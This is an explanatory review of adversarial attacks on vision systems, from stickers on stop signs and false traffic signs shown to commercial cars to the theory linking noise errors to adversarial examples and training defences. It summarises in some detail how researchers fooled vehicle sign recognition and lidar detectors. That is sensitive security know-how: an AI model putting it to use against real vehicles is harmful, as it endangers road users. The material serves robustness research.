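The figures so far come from tests that differ in how realistic they are. In the least realistic, researchers use software to add the attack to an image or a recording, as in the lidar study. The next level uses single photographs of a real attack, and the one after that uses video taken from changing distances. A more realistic test uses a full driving system, in which other software tracks the detected objects, plans a route and works the brakes. The most realistic test uses a commercial vehicle whose software the researchers cannot inspect.

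An attack that often fools a detector can still fail to change what the car does. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors would make a car fail to stop. They filmed the printed signs from the position of a passing car, between 45 and 4 metres away, and measured how often each detector missed them in each stretch of road. They then ran driving software in a simulator and deleted the stop sign from the detector's output at those rates.

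The most effective attack hid the stop sign in 71.2% of frames on average. Yet at speeds where the car reliably stopped for a clean sign, none of the attacks made it cross the stop line. Tracking software keeps an object in memory through a few missed frames, so an attack has to hide the sign long enough for the software to drop it before the car reaches its braking distance, about 15 metres at 30 miles an hour. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames despite the attack.

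The 71.2% figure also overstates the stickers' effect. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and in the five furthest ones the detector never found a clean stop sign either. The detector's average miss rate for the clean sign, calculated the same way, is 66.4%. The stickers made a difference within 10 metres, which was too late to matter.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which missing the sign changes what the car does. The share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose by around 70 percentage points on average. Against the detector YOLO v5 at 35 miles an hour, it rose from 0% to 100%, although the share of frames with the sign hidden rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. The share of frames is therefore a poor measure of danger unless we also know the distances at which the detector misses the sign.

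The original attacks sometimes worked. With gentler braking and different tracking settings, one of them caused violations in up to half the runs. An existing adversarial T-shirt pattern, which hides the person wearing it, led to simulated collisions in about 47% of runs before any redesign.

### Hiding signs from commercial cars

Much of the same team then tested production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They used four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods for hiding stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from detectors. Because the cars' software was closed, they designed the patterns against two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They then drove past the attacked signs on the roof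 of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public detector, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred between research models.

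One of the three methods was the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, so the stop-sign example can be followed from level to level.

| Test of the sticker method | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor video, original experiment | Detector misses the sign in a frame | 63.5% |
| Outdoor video, 4 to 45 metres | Detector misses the sign in a frame | 71.2% (clean sign: 66.4%) |
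| Driving software in a simulator, 25 mph | Car crosses the stop line | 0 of 10 runs |
| Same simulator, redesigned pattern | Car crosses the stop line | 10 of 10 runs |
| Four commercial cars, 5 mph | Car fails to display the sign | 1 of 10 combinations |

Wang and colleagues think that a memory for signs may be a major reason for the low rate. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and dropped it only after driving past the spot. Suppose the car has *m* separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack works on each with probability *x*. An attack that hides a real sign must work every time, which has probability *x*ᵐ. An attack that creates a false sign has to work only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. With five chances and *x* = 0.5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and creating succeeds 97% of the time.

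They applied a fuller version of this formula to the published hiding attacks, this time testing the attacks on the detectors they were designed for. The sticker method succeeded in 56.8% of frames but only 6.6% of encounters with a sign. The formula probably makes hiding look harder than it is, because it multiplies the chances as if they were independent, and a pattern that fools a detector at 12 metres will usually fool it at 11 metres too.

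Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not match the results for individual cars. All six attacks failed on the one car that showed no memory for signs, and the car that two attacks fooled did have a memory. Many patterns probably failed to transfer from the public detectors to the cars' own software.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 miles an hour, so a car took about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign. At 30 miles an hour it would take less than 4 seconds. Under the team's formula, a slower approach gives the car more chances to detect the sign, so hiding attacks might work better at normal road speeds. The team also ran each combination only three times, so a result of "always" or "never" is only a rough guide.

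### DiffSign

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) reports a much higher success rate for an attack that creates false signs. The attack, DiffSign, steers an image generator towards pictures that resemble a logo or street art but that a detector identifies as a traffic sign. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

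The team tested the attack on two commercial systems from leading car brands, one with a false 5 km/h speed limit and the other with a false "Children Crossing" sign. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either directly in front of the car or off to one side. A person in the back seat watched the displays for the false sign, which appeared in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario. The team moved the car away and cleared its memory between runs so that an earlier success could not carry over.

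This is strong evidence that some current commercial systems are vulnerable, but it covers only two systems, a few dozen drives and one kind of weather. It also shows only that the sign appeared on a display. The evidence that DiffSign can make a car brake comes from a simulator, where a false stop sign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. Rival attacks caused none, mainly because the detector picked up their patterns too late. In separate tests on video frames, the false stop sign worked 85.4% of the time on sunny days but only 47.8% at night. The false speed limit worked almost as well at night as by day.

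The 97% is compatible with the 6.67% from the earlier cars because DiffSign succeeded if the car made one mistake, whereas the hiding attacks succeeded only if it kept making them. Wang and colleagues estimate a similar gap within a single published method that can do either, with a success rate on unfamiliar detectors of 64.2% for creating false signs and 12.4% for hiding real ones.

In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that DiffSign's picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an actual sign. In a further test, people relied mostly on the lettering. When Ma and colleagues removed the lettering from the description they gave the image generator, only 19% of people still recognised a stop sign, but the attack worked on detectors 82% of the time. Removing the sign's shape instead reduced the attack's success to 62%. The detectors seem to have learned to recognise stop signs by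 different features than people do, and that difference doesn't depend on blur or noise.

### Models that learned from real recordings

The clean-training account's third prediction is that models trained on real sensor recordings should be much safer. Driving models are a good test, since they learn largely from camera and lidar recordings made on real roads. But attacks have worked on nearly every part of these systems. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a survey by Yan and Yin (2025), lists attacks on sign recognition, vehicle detection, lidar perception, lane detection, the prediction of other vehicles' paths, and mapping.

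The lidar study puts a rough limit on how much real recordings can have helped. Two of its three detectors were trained on real recordings from KITTI, and the attack fooled them more than 80% of the time. Even if it would have fooled copies trained on idealised scans every time, the real recordings lowered its success rate by less than 20 percentage points. That is compatible with the moderate version of the account but not with the strong one.

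Real recordings can still be clean if the cars drove mostly in fair weather with well-kept sensors, and this may leave a model with few examples of rain and fog. But clean training data explains less about the lidar attack, which used sparse and partly hidden cars of the kind the recordings already contained. KITTI labels how much of each object is hidden.

The commercial cars resisted 28 of the 30 hiding attacks, which the defender might also cite as support. Their makers keep the software closed, so outsiders cannot tell what the networks were trained on, though the data probably included images from the cars' own cameras. But the resistance has at least two other likely causes, the cars' memory for signs and the failure of attack patterns to carry over, and neither depends on how clean the training images were. All four cars read every unaltered sign correctly, yet one missed the stop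 sign in every run of two attacks, and DiffSign often worked. These results would be hard to explain if varied recordings had removed the weakness.

The lidar results suggest that the training data had a different kind of gap. The recordings had many sparse clusters of points labeled "car", but no sparse clusters close to the sensor, with nothing in front of them, to teach the detector that these are not cars. More driving would not have supplied any, because a real car in that position returns far more points. Adding rain, dust or electronic noise to the recordings would not fill this gap, and might widen it by teaching the detector to accept cars with even more points missing.

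*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists insufficient training data as one of three possible explanations for adversarial examples in general. Its example is a training set that leaves out some features of the objects, not one whose pictures are too sharp or too well lit. The broad version of the account is untestable because it is circular. The lidar case avoids this problem because the laws of optics determine which point clouds a real car can produce, so researchers could have identified the impossible ones before testing any detector.

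## Do errors on randomly noisy images predict adversarial examples?

If clean training explains why attacks work, then networks that attackers can fool should also fail often under random disturbances. Digital images allow the most exact test, because researchers can add a precise amount of noise and measure the distance to the nearest error. The strongest evidence for a link comes from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which argues that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are signs of the same weakness, and that a network's error rate in noise roughly predicts how close its adversarial examples are.

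They mostly used Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to every colour value in the picture. Each number is drawn separately from a bell curve centred on zero. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of these numbers, with colour values running from 0 to 1. At σ = 0.1, a typical colour value changes by about 25 on the usual 0–255 scale, which looks like heavy grain. The error rate μ is the share of noisy copies of a picture that the network gets wrong.

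### From an error rate to a distance

The argument starts with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. The smallest successful attack has size *d*, the straight-line distance from the clean picture to the boundary. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

Noise moves the picture in a random direction through a space with thousands of dimensions, but a move parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. Because the noise is independent and equally strong in every colour value, that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The classifier errs when it exceeds *d*, so

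μ = Φ(−*d*/σ).

Here Φ(*t*) is the normal distribution function, the probability that a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 falls below *t*. Solving for the distance gives

*d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function run backwards, from a probability to a value of *t*. It is negative for any error rate below one half, so *d* is positive.

Ford and colleagues work through an example with pictures the size of those in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of a picture wrong at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original picture. A typical noisy copy is σ√3,072, or about 5.54, from the original, which is more than 20 times as far. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the picture moves each colour value by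 about 1/255 of its range.

The gap comes from the number of dimensions. If an image had only three numbers, the same noise would typically move it a distance of 0.17, and the nearest error would still be 0.23 away. Adding pixels increases the total length of the noise but not how far it typically moves the image towards the boundary.

Making the classifier more accurate in noise moves the nearest error surprisingly little, as the formula shows for σ = 0.1.

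| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Distance to a typical noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 5.54 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 5.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 5.54 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 5.54 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 5.54 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance. For comparison, an attack that changes every colour value by the common limit of 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. A classifier could therefore make almost no errors on randomly noisy images and still have an error well within an attacker's reach.

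*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) related the two quantities before Ford and colleagues did. It contains a theorem for linear classifiers that also covers noise whose strength differs by direction. In that case, the result depends on how strong the noise is in the direction of the boundary. Sensor noise that is heavy overall but weak in that direction would therefore be little help in estimating how close the nearest error is.

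### How closely real networks follow the formula

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still works for them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used an iterative attack to look for the nearest error. They ran these tests on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The networks included ordinary ones, some trained on noisy pictures, and one trained adversarially.

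Most test images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, with errors somewhat further from the images than they would be if the boundary were flat. The attack gives only an upper limit on the true distance to the nearest error, and Ford and colleagues stopped it at a distance of 1. Their plots also show medians for groups of 50 images, which hide some of the variation between images.

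For one CIFAR-10 picture in the appendix, random errors and the attack evidently crossed much the same boundary. At σ = 0.05, the network got about 1.7% of noisy copies wrong. The formula puts the nearest error at 0.11 from the clean picture, and the attack found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the noisy copies that the network got wrong. Each copy was about 2.8 from the clean picture, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still got it wrong. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise that point in unrelated directions and leaves the part that the errors have in common, which is the shift towards the boundary.

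Resistance to attacks and resistance to noise usually rise together in these experiments, but MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is an exception. An adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations of the digits but did worse than an ordinary network in most kinds of noise. Its accuracy was 78.2% in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network, and 27.5% compared with 81.4% when random pixels were turned black. This is probably because the pictures are nearly black and white, so a network can remove any small change by treating every pixel as either fully dark or fully light. Doing so makes the boundary far from flat.

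### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The formula for *d* is exact only for flat boundaries. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape, but it concerns a different distance.

If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of one picture wrong at noise level σ, with μ below one half, the theorem guarantees that the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and any other shape puts the errors at least as close. Just as a circle encloses a given area with the least fence, a flat boundary encloses a given share of the noise with the fewest points near its edge.

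If a network misclassifies 1% of images with random noise of σ = 0.1, at least half of those noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network's design or training. Pushing those errors farther away requires lowering the error rate on noisy images.

However, the theorem applies to noisy copies of a picture and guarantees nothing about the clean one. A classifier could be right about every image within a distance of 5.71 from the clean picture and wrong about everything beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would fall beyond that distance. A typical noisy copy would then be only 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture would be 5.71 from one, so no small attack on it could succeed.

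Measurements, rather than the theorem, indicate that real networks do not have such boundaries around most pictures. For the five networks Ford and colleagues tested, the distances from noisy pictures were already close to the theorem's upper limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased those distances mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

Other theorems apply similar reasoning to whole classes of images. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes these as theories in which adversarial examples follow from ordinary test error.

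### What training on noise changed

If clean training explains why attacks work, training on realistic disturbances should remove most of them. Ford and colleagues trained networks on images with fresh Gaussian noise added each time, at strengths from zero up to a set maximum. This moderately improved resistance to small attacks, though adversarial training improved it more. They presented this as further evidence of the link between errors on noisy images and adversarial examples, and did not propose noise training as a defence.

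They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on a benchmark of common corruptions. One of these, shot noise, imitates the random arrival of light in a dim scene. The maximum noise level in training was 0.1.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions, average | 76.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Most severe fog | 76.6% | 38.0% | 44.2% |
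| Most severe loss of contrast | 85.7% | 19.4% | 55.3% |

Training on noise greatly improved accuracy on a related kind of noise, but it roughly halved accuracy in severe fog and reduced it even more when images lost contrast. So noise training did not make the network tolerant of poor images in general.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found the same losses and offered an explanation. Two of the team had also worked on the earlier paper, so this is not a fully independent replication. Photographs consist mostly of broad variations in brightness and colour, whereas Gaussian noise has relatively more fine detail. Training on noise therefore encourages a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast distort. When the team added noise consisting only of very broad patterns, the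 ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained and adversarially trained ones.

Yin and colleagues tried training a network on noise with the same mixture of broad and fine patterns as their simulated fog, but accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Their explanation accounts well for the effects of Gaussian noise, but engineers evidently cannot use it to choose which disturbance to add for fog.

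Even a small change to the noise used in training can lower a network's accuracy. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier from the printing experiments, on pictures with the most severe Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's public files, which had been compressed as JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference, and nobody had chosen it to fool the network. For one image, the network's label changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine".

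Averaged over all five strengths of Gaussian noise, compression lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy from 67.5% to 40.3%, while an ordinary Inception v3 fell only from 40.3% to 36.6%. Compression therefore reduced the advantage from noise training from 27 points to about four. This supports one part of the clean-training account, since an ordinary image-processing step caused many errors without any attacker. But it also suggests that training on one disturbance may give little protection against a slightly altered version of it.

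### Later challenges

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, found that pictures vulnerable to a small attack can withstand much larger random perturbations. They trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and measured how large an attack each picture needed to be misclassified. They gave each vulnerable picture 2,000 random perturbations. With perturbations up to five times as long as the successful attack, only 2.6% of vulnerable test pictures were misclassified even once in the median task. At ten times the length, 40.6% were. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whose pictures have many more pixels, the share at ten times the length was 2.5%.

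They also proved that, near a flat boundary, the chance of a random perturbation crossing it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the nearest error is at distance ε and the noise fills a ball of radius δ, the chance is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(*n*/2), where *n* is the number of colour values. For a CIFAR-10 picture with δ ten times ε, this limit is about one in ten million.

Two thousand tries at those odds should produce an error for at most about 0.02% of pictures, far below the 40.6% that Sutton and colleagues observed. Curved boundaries may explain the gap, but their attack could also explain much of it. The attack moved each picture along a single straight line, so it often overestimated the distance to the nearest error. If the true distance was about 60% of the measured one, a flat boundary would give an error rate of roughly one in 2,000, and 2,000 tries would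 then produce an error for many pictures.

These results do not contradict Ford and colleagues. Errors on noisy images are evidence of a nearby adversarial example, but seeing no errors is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.1 and finds no errors. The tester can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. If the boundary is flat, this only means that the nearest error is more than 0.27 away. Showing that it is more than 0.48 away with the same test would take about three million copies.

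Ford and colleagues recommended noise tests for the more limited purpose of detecting defences that only appear to work. Several published defences had disrupted the gradients that attacks follow, so the attacks failed to find errors that were still there. None of those defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have given an early warning. But the MNIST network shows that a defence can fail a noise test and still work, at least against small perturbations.

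*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) concludes that the two kinds of robustness are independent. The researchers trained a network on ten common disturbances, including noise, blur, rotation and changes in lighting. On disturbed pictures, it kept 97% of its clean accuracy on average, while an ordinary network kept 85%. Against an iterative attack with full access to the network, the specially trained network kept 1% and the ordinary one kept 0%.

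This result is a serious problem for the strong version of the clean-training account, but less of one for the formula. The attacks changed colour values by 0.5% to 5% of their range. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the usual ImageNet size, changing every value by 0.5% moves the image a distance of about 1.9. A linear classifier with a 1% error rate under very heavy noise (σ = 0.4) would still have an error at a distance of 0.93. Disturbance training could therefore have moved the boundary outwards and still left it within the attacker's reach.

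Laugros and colleagues found no overall benefit from adversarial training because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out across the ten disturbances, but their results do show a link with Gaussian noise. Adversarially trained networks kept 91 to 96% of their accuracy in that noise, compared with 81% for the ordinary network, though they did worse when contrast was low. Ford and colleagues also found both the improvement in noise and the loss in low contrast.

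### A shared geometry without a known cause

The correlation between noise errors and adversarial examples would look much the same whether missing noise in the training images, unhelpful features or something else had put the boundary so close, so it doesn't favor the clean-training account. The distance formula describes only where the boundary lies, and any process that put a flat boundary there would produce the same relation. The noise-trained networks of Ford and colleagues also lay close to the predicted line. Adding noise to the training set moved the boundary further away, but a 1% error rate in noise still implied a nearby adversarial example.

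The noise-trained networks also show that training on a disturbance is not enough to make a network handle it well on new pictures. At σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy versions of its training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy versions of new pictures. It had trained on a fresh sample of noise every time, so it did not lack examples of noise. More varied training pictures might have helped, which would fit Schmidt and colleagues' explanation that training sets are too small.

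Some evidence suggests that noise training works much better when data are plentiful. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial visual task in which they could approximate unlimited training data. Without noise, adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting attacks to realistic inputs cut adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors lay near the true boundary between classes, where people also find the pictures difficult.

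This is the best result here for the clean-training account, because plentiful data alone did not remove the vulnerability and adding noise removed most of it. However, it comes from a controlled task with unlimited examples, which no photograph collection offers. On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that even heavy noise in training barely reduced the share of pictures they could attack, and it greatly reduced accuracy. Their attacks could change a picture by a distance of up to 5, so their measure would have missed a modest shift in the boundary.

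These distances also describe faint digital changes, whereas stickers on a stop sign are much larger. Suppose stickers cover a tenth of a 32-by-32 picture and change each colour value there by half its range. This moves the picture a distance of about 8.8, further than typical noise at σ = 0.1. If the boundary were flat, with the nearest error at 0.23 and every colour value equally important, changing each colour value in that tenth by about 4% of its range would be enough to cross it. The attacker could use the rest of the change the stickers allow to make up for losses in printing and photography. The experiments with small perturbations do not show whether real boundaries stay flat over such distances.

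## Does training on degraded images remove the vulnerability?

The second prediction of the clean-training account is that training on realistic disturbances should remove most attacks. Ford and colleagues trained networks on Gaussian noise, which made them only moderately harder to attack, but a defender of the account can reply that Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for the faults of a real camera. A proper test needs a network that has learned to handle degraded images in general, and in 2018 it was doubtful whether anyone could train one.

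### From one kind of noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained nine networks based on ResNet-50 to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. One network trained on ordinary colour photographs, and each of the others trained on a single kind of altered picture, such as blurred, rotated or low-contrast ones. The networks consistently beat human observers on the alterations they had trained on.

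The training helped with a few other alterations and did harm with others. Two of the alterations, salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount within a fixed range. A network trained on either kind scored close to chance on the other. The team then trained two networks on eight kinds of picture at once, leaving out one kind of noise each time. These networks handled all eight well but got only 11 to 14% of pictures right with the noise they had never seen, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it.

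A defender of the clean-image explanation could use this result to explain why noise training stops so few attacks: an attack would be another unfamiliar disturbance, and training on familiar ones doesn't carry over to it. But Geirhos and colleagues point out that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so nobody can train on them all. If a network needs examples of every disturbance, adding rain, blur and glare to the training set protects it against those, but there is no reason to expect it to protect against stickers.

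Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, later found that training on Gaussian noise does improve accuracy on other corruptions if the noise has the right strength. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with noise added to half the pictures in each batch. With the best noise level, σ = 0.5, average accuracy on a benchmark of common corruptions rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. On the blur, weather and digital corruptions alone, which the network had not trained on, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

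Rusak and colleagues note that the 2018 experiment used far stronger noise. Geirhos and colleagues also made that test harder by turning the pictures grey and cutting their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. The best way to train with noise remains unsettled. Rusak and colleagues found that a single well-chosen noise level worked better than a mixture on the other corruptions, whereas *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) recommends varying the level, on the grounds that networks memorise a fixed one.

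The largest training sets are no longer clean. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a huge collection of web pictures and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed ones like those in the standard benchmark. Good scores on that benchmark may therefore only show that a model was trained on similar distortions. So the researchers designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, including one that scatters fragments of other pictures over the object, and tested 58 models and 19 people. Scores varied widely between models, but the best models matched or beat the best people.

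Li and colleagues did not attack the models, so their results do not directly measure worst-case performance. But training on messy images has evidently not made models immune to attack. Vision-language models generally learn from web images, and *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* was still discussing the causes of their vulnerability in 2026. This is only a loose test of the clean-training explanation, because there are no otherwise identical models trained only on clean images for comparison.

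### Training that follows the development of eyesight

Lu and colleagues (2025) trained such twins. They gathered measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to alter the training pictures in three ways, so that a network starts with something like a newborn's view and ends with an adult's.

- **Sharpness.** A person with 20/600 vision, roughly that of a newborn, sees at 20 feet what an adult with normal sight sees at 600. For a picture 100 pixels wide, the team imitated this with a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation is 4 pixels. The blur shrinks as simulated eyesight improves.
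- **Colour.** Each picture is a mixture of its grey and full-colour versions. The colour share rises from 0% for a newborn to 100% for an adult.
- **Contrast.** Software splits the picture into wave-like patterns, from broad to fine, and deletes the faint ones. At age *t*, it deletes every pattern with a power below about *P* · β · (1 − *C*ₜ). Here *P* is the power of the strongest pattern, *C*ₜ is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much a newborn misses. (A further term can lower the threshold faster.)

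In the version the team attacked, β was 1/10,000. When *C*ₜ is 0.5, a pattern disappears if it has less than 1/20,000 of the power of the strongest one. Each pass through the training pictures counted as two months of age, so the simulated eyesight would reach age 25 after 150 of the 300 passes.

The comparison network was a ResNet-50 trained on sharp pictures throughout, although both networks also received the usual random alterations, including some blur, greyscale and changes in brightness. The experiment therefore compares training on a little random degradation with training on much more, in a planned order.

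Both networks were then tested against attacks with full access to their gradients. At the strongest setting, under the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack from the printing experiment, the ordinary network was right 17% of the time and the network with the simulated childhood 40%. Under projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, the figures were 11% and 39%. These figures are averages over three trained copies of each network. The simulated childhood modestly reduced accuracy on images that weren't attacked, by 4.3 percentage points from 63.0% on a collection of 1.5 million photographs.

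The early degradation probably changed which features the network learned to use, rather than preparing it for degraded pictures at test time. Every test used sharp pictures, but the network with the simulated childhood had spent much of its training on blurred and faded ones. The other network had trained almost entirely on pictures like those in the test. If the benefit came from matching training to test conditions, the other network should have done better under attack too.

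Other tests support this. Lu and colleagues showed the networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as an aeroplane's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, the share that matched the shape was 0.34 for the ordinary network, 0.83 for the one with the simulated childhood, and about 0.96 for adults. Two other versions of the schedule also fitted the pattern that networks relying more on shape resisted attack better, although the team trained only one copy of each for this comparison.

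However, reliance on shape cannot be the whole reason. The team also trained networks adversarially, and these resisted gradient attacks well even though they relied less on shape than any network trained with the simulated childhood. A network can evidently become harder to attack in more than one way.

### Which degradation mattered

Most earlier work of this kind concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues trained networks with each alteration alone and in every combination, and found that contrast mattered far more than blur. Shape reliance was 0.73 with the contrast schedule alone, 0.41 with blur alone, and 0.85 with all three. Contrast was also the most useful single alteration against attacks, though combining them worked best. Again, they trained only one network per condition.

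This detail fits poorly with the clean-training account, because blur is the alteration most like a fault in the sensing chain. The contrast step is less like a lens effect. Fog or weak light fades strong and faint patterns together, but this step keeps the strong ones intact and removes the faint ones completely. The closest everyday process is probably JPEG compression, which also discards faint detail.

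The procedure may work because an attack with a tight limit has to use faint patterns. If these patterns are missing early in training, the network has less chance to base its decisions on them, so an attacker who adds some later has less to exploit. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

To test whether the order of the stages mattered, they trained a network on the same levels of blur, colour and contrast in random order. It relied less on shape than the network that followed the human order. But they measured only shape reliance in this control, so we don't know whether the random order would have protected the network against attacks just as well. An engineer who wants to add degraded images to a training set would need to know that.

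In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) also trained networks on pictures that go from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. They used videos of objects, and the networks learned without labels. Networks given this early stage and then ordinary training recognised objects and judged depth better than those given ordinary training alone, including on unfamiliar kinds of picture. The tests the researchers list cover corrupted pictures, silhouettes and depth, but not adversarial attacks.

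### How strong were the attacks?

The gains under attack look much smaller given how small the attacks were. At the strongest setting, Lu and colleagues let the sign method and projected gradient descent change each colour value by up to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about a quarter of one level in an ordinary image file, so saving the attacked picture would round most of the change away. The common limit of 8/255 is 31 times as large.

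Attacks this small would probably not survive being printed and photographed. Printing and photographing undid 61% of Kurakin and colleagues' fast attacks, even though those were eight times as large. Lu and colleagues' experiment was entirely digital, so its result can't be applied to stickers without further evidence.

They also report large gains against "black-box attacks", meaning attacks without access to the network's internals. For these attacks they used three kinds of random noise and did not search for the worst case. Ford and colleagues recommended testing on noise to detect sham defences, and these results can serve as that test. This network passed, with about 50% higher accuracy than the ordinary one under the heaviest Gaussian noise, so its resistance to gradient attacks is probably real.

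The comparison with adversarial training has the same limitation. Lu and colleagues adversarially trained networks on attacks of up to 4/255, about 16 times as strong as the strongest attack they tested. These networks did well against the gradient attacks. Networks given the simulated childhood were about twice as accurate as them under the heaviest salt-and-pepper noise, did as well or better on most kinds of degraded image except JPEG compression, and took less than a quarter of the computing time. Lu and colleagues call their method a competitive alternative. That seems fair for random disturbances, but they didn't test the stronger attacks that adversarial training was preparing the networks for.

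Rusak and colleagues used the same limit of 0.001, also with ResNet-50. They also measured how much random noise each network could withstand, so typical and worst-case disturbances can be compared directly. The noise column below gives the median length of the Gaussian noise needed to make a network misclassify a picture. The "hardest noise" in the third row comes from a second network, which learned during training what distribution of random noise was hardest for the classifier.

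| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise needed for an error | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 39.0 | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 74.8 | 28.1% |
| Hardest noise | 75.7% | 136.7 | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | not given | 58.5% |

Training on Gaussian noise nearly doubled the amount of noise a network could tolerate and raised its accuracy under attack by ten points. Training on the hardest noise nearly doubled the tolerance again but raised accuracy under attack by only half a point. If noise tolerance and accuracy under attack both depended on the same distance to a flat boundary, the second improvement should have moved the nearest errors outwards about as much as the first. Past a certain point, tolerance of random noise seems to grow without much improvement in accuracy under attack.

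The small limit also explains an apparent conflict between studies. The network that Laugros and colleagues trained on ten disturbances had almost no resistance to attack, but even their weakest attacks were five times this limit. Training on degraded pictures may move the decision boundary far enough to stop many attacks of size 0.001 but almost none of size 0.005. The moderate version of the clean-training account predicts this kind of improvement, but the strong version requires such training to stop most attacks, and this result falls far short of that.

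### A simpler schedule and a stronger attack

*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, the December 2025 paper that proposed training from heavy blur to full sharpness, includes an attack eight times as strong. Its schedule changes only the blur. On CIFAR-10, a network spends 13 passes on pictures blurred by 2 pixels, 27 passes mostly on pictures blurred by 1 pixel, and 160 passes mostly on sharp ones. The schedule keeps bringing back some blurred pictures because the network would otherwise lose what it had learned from them. During the last stage, about one picture in five is blurred.

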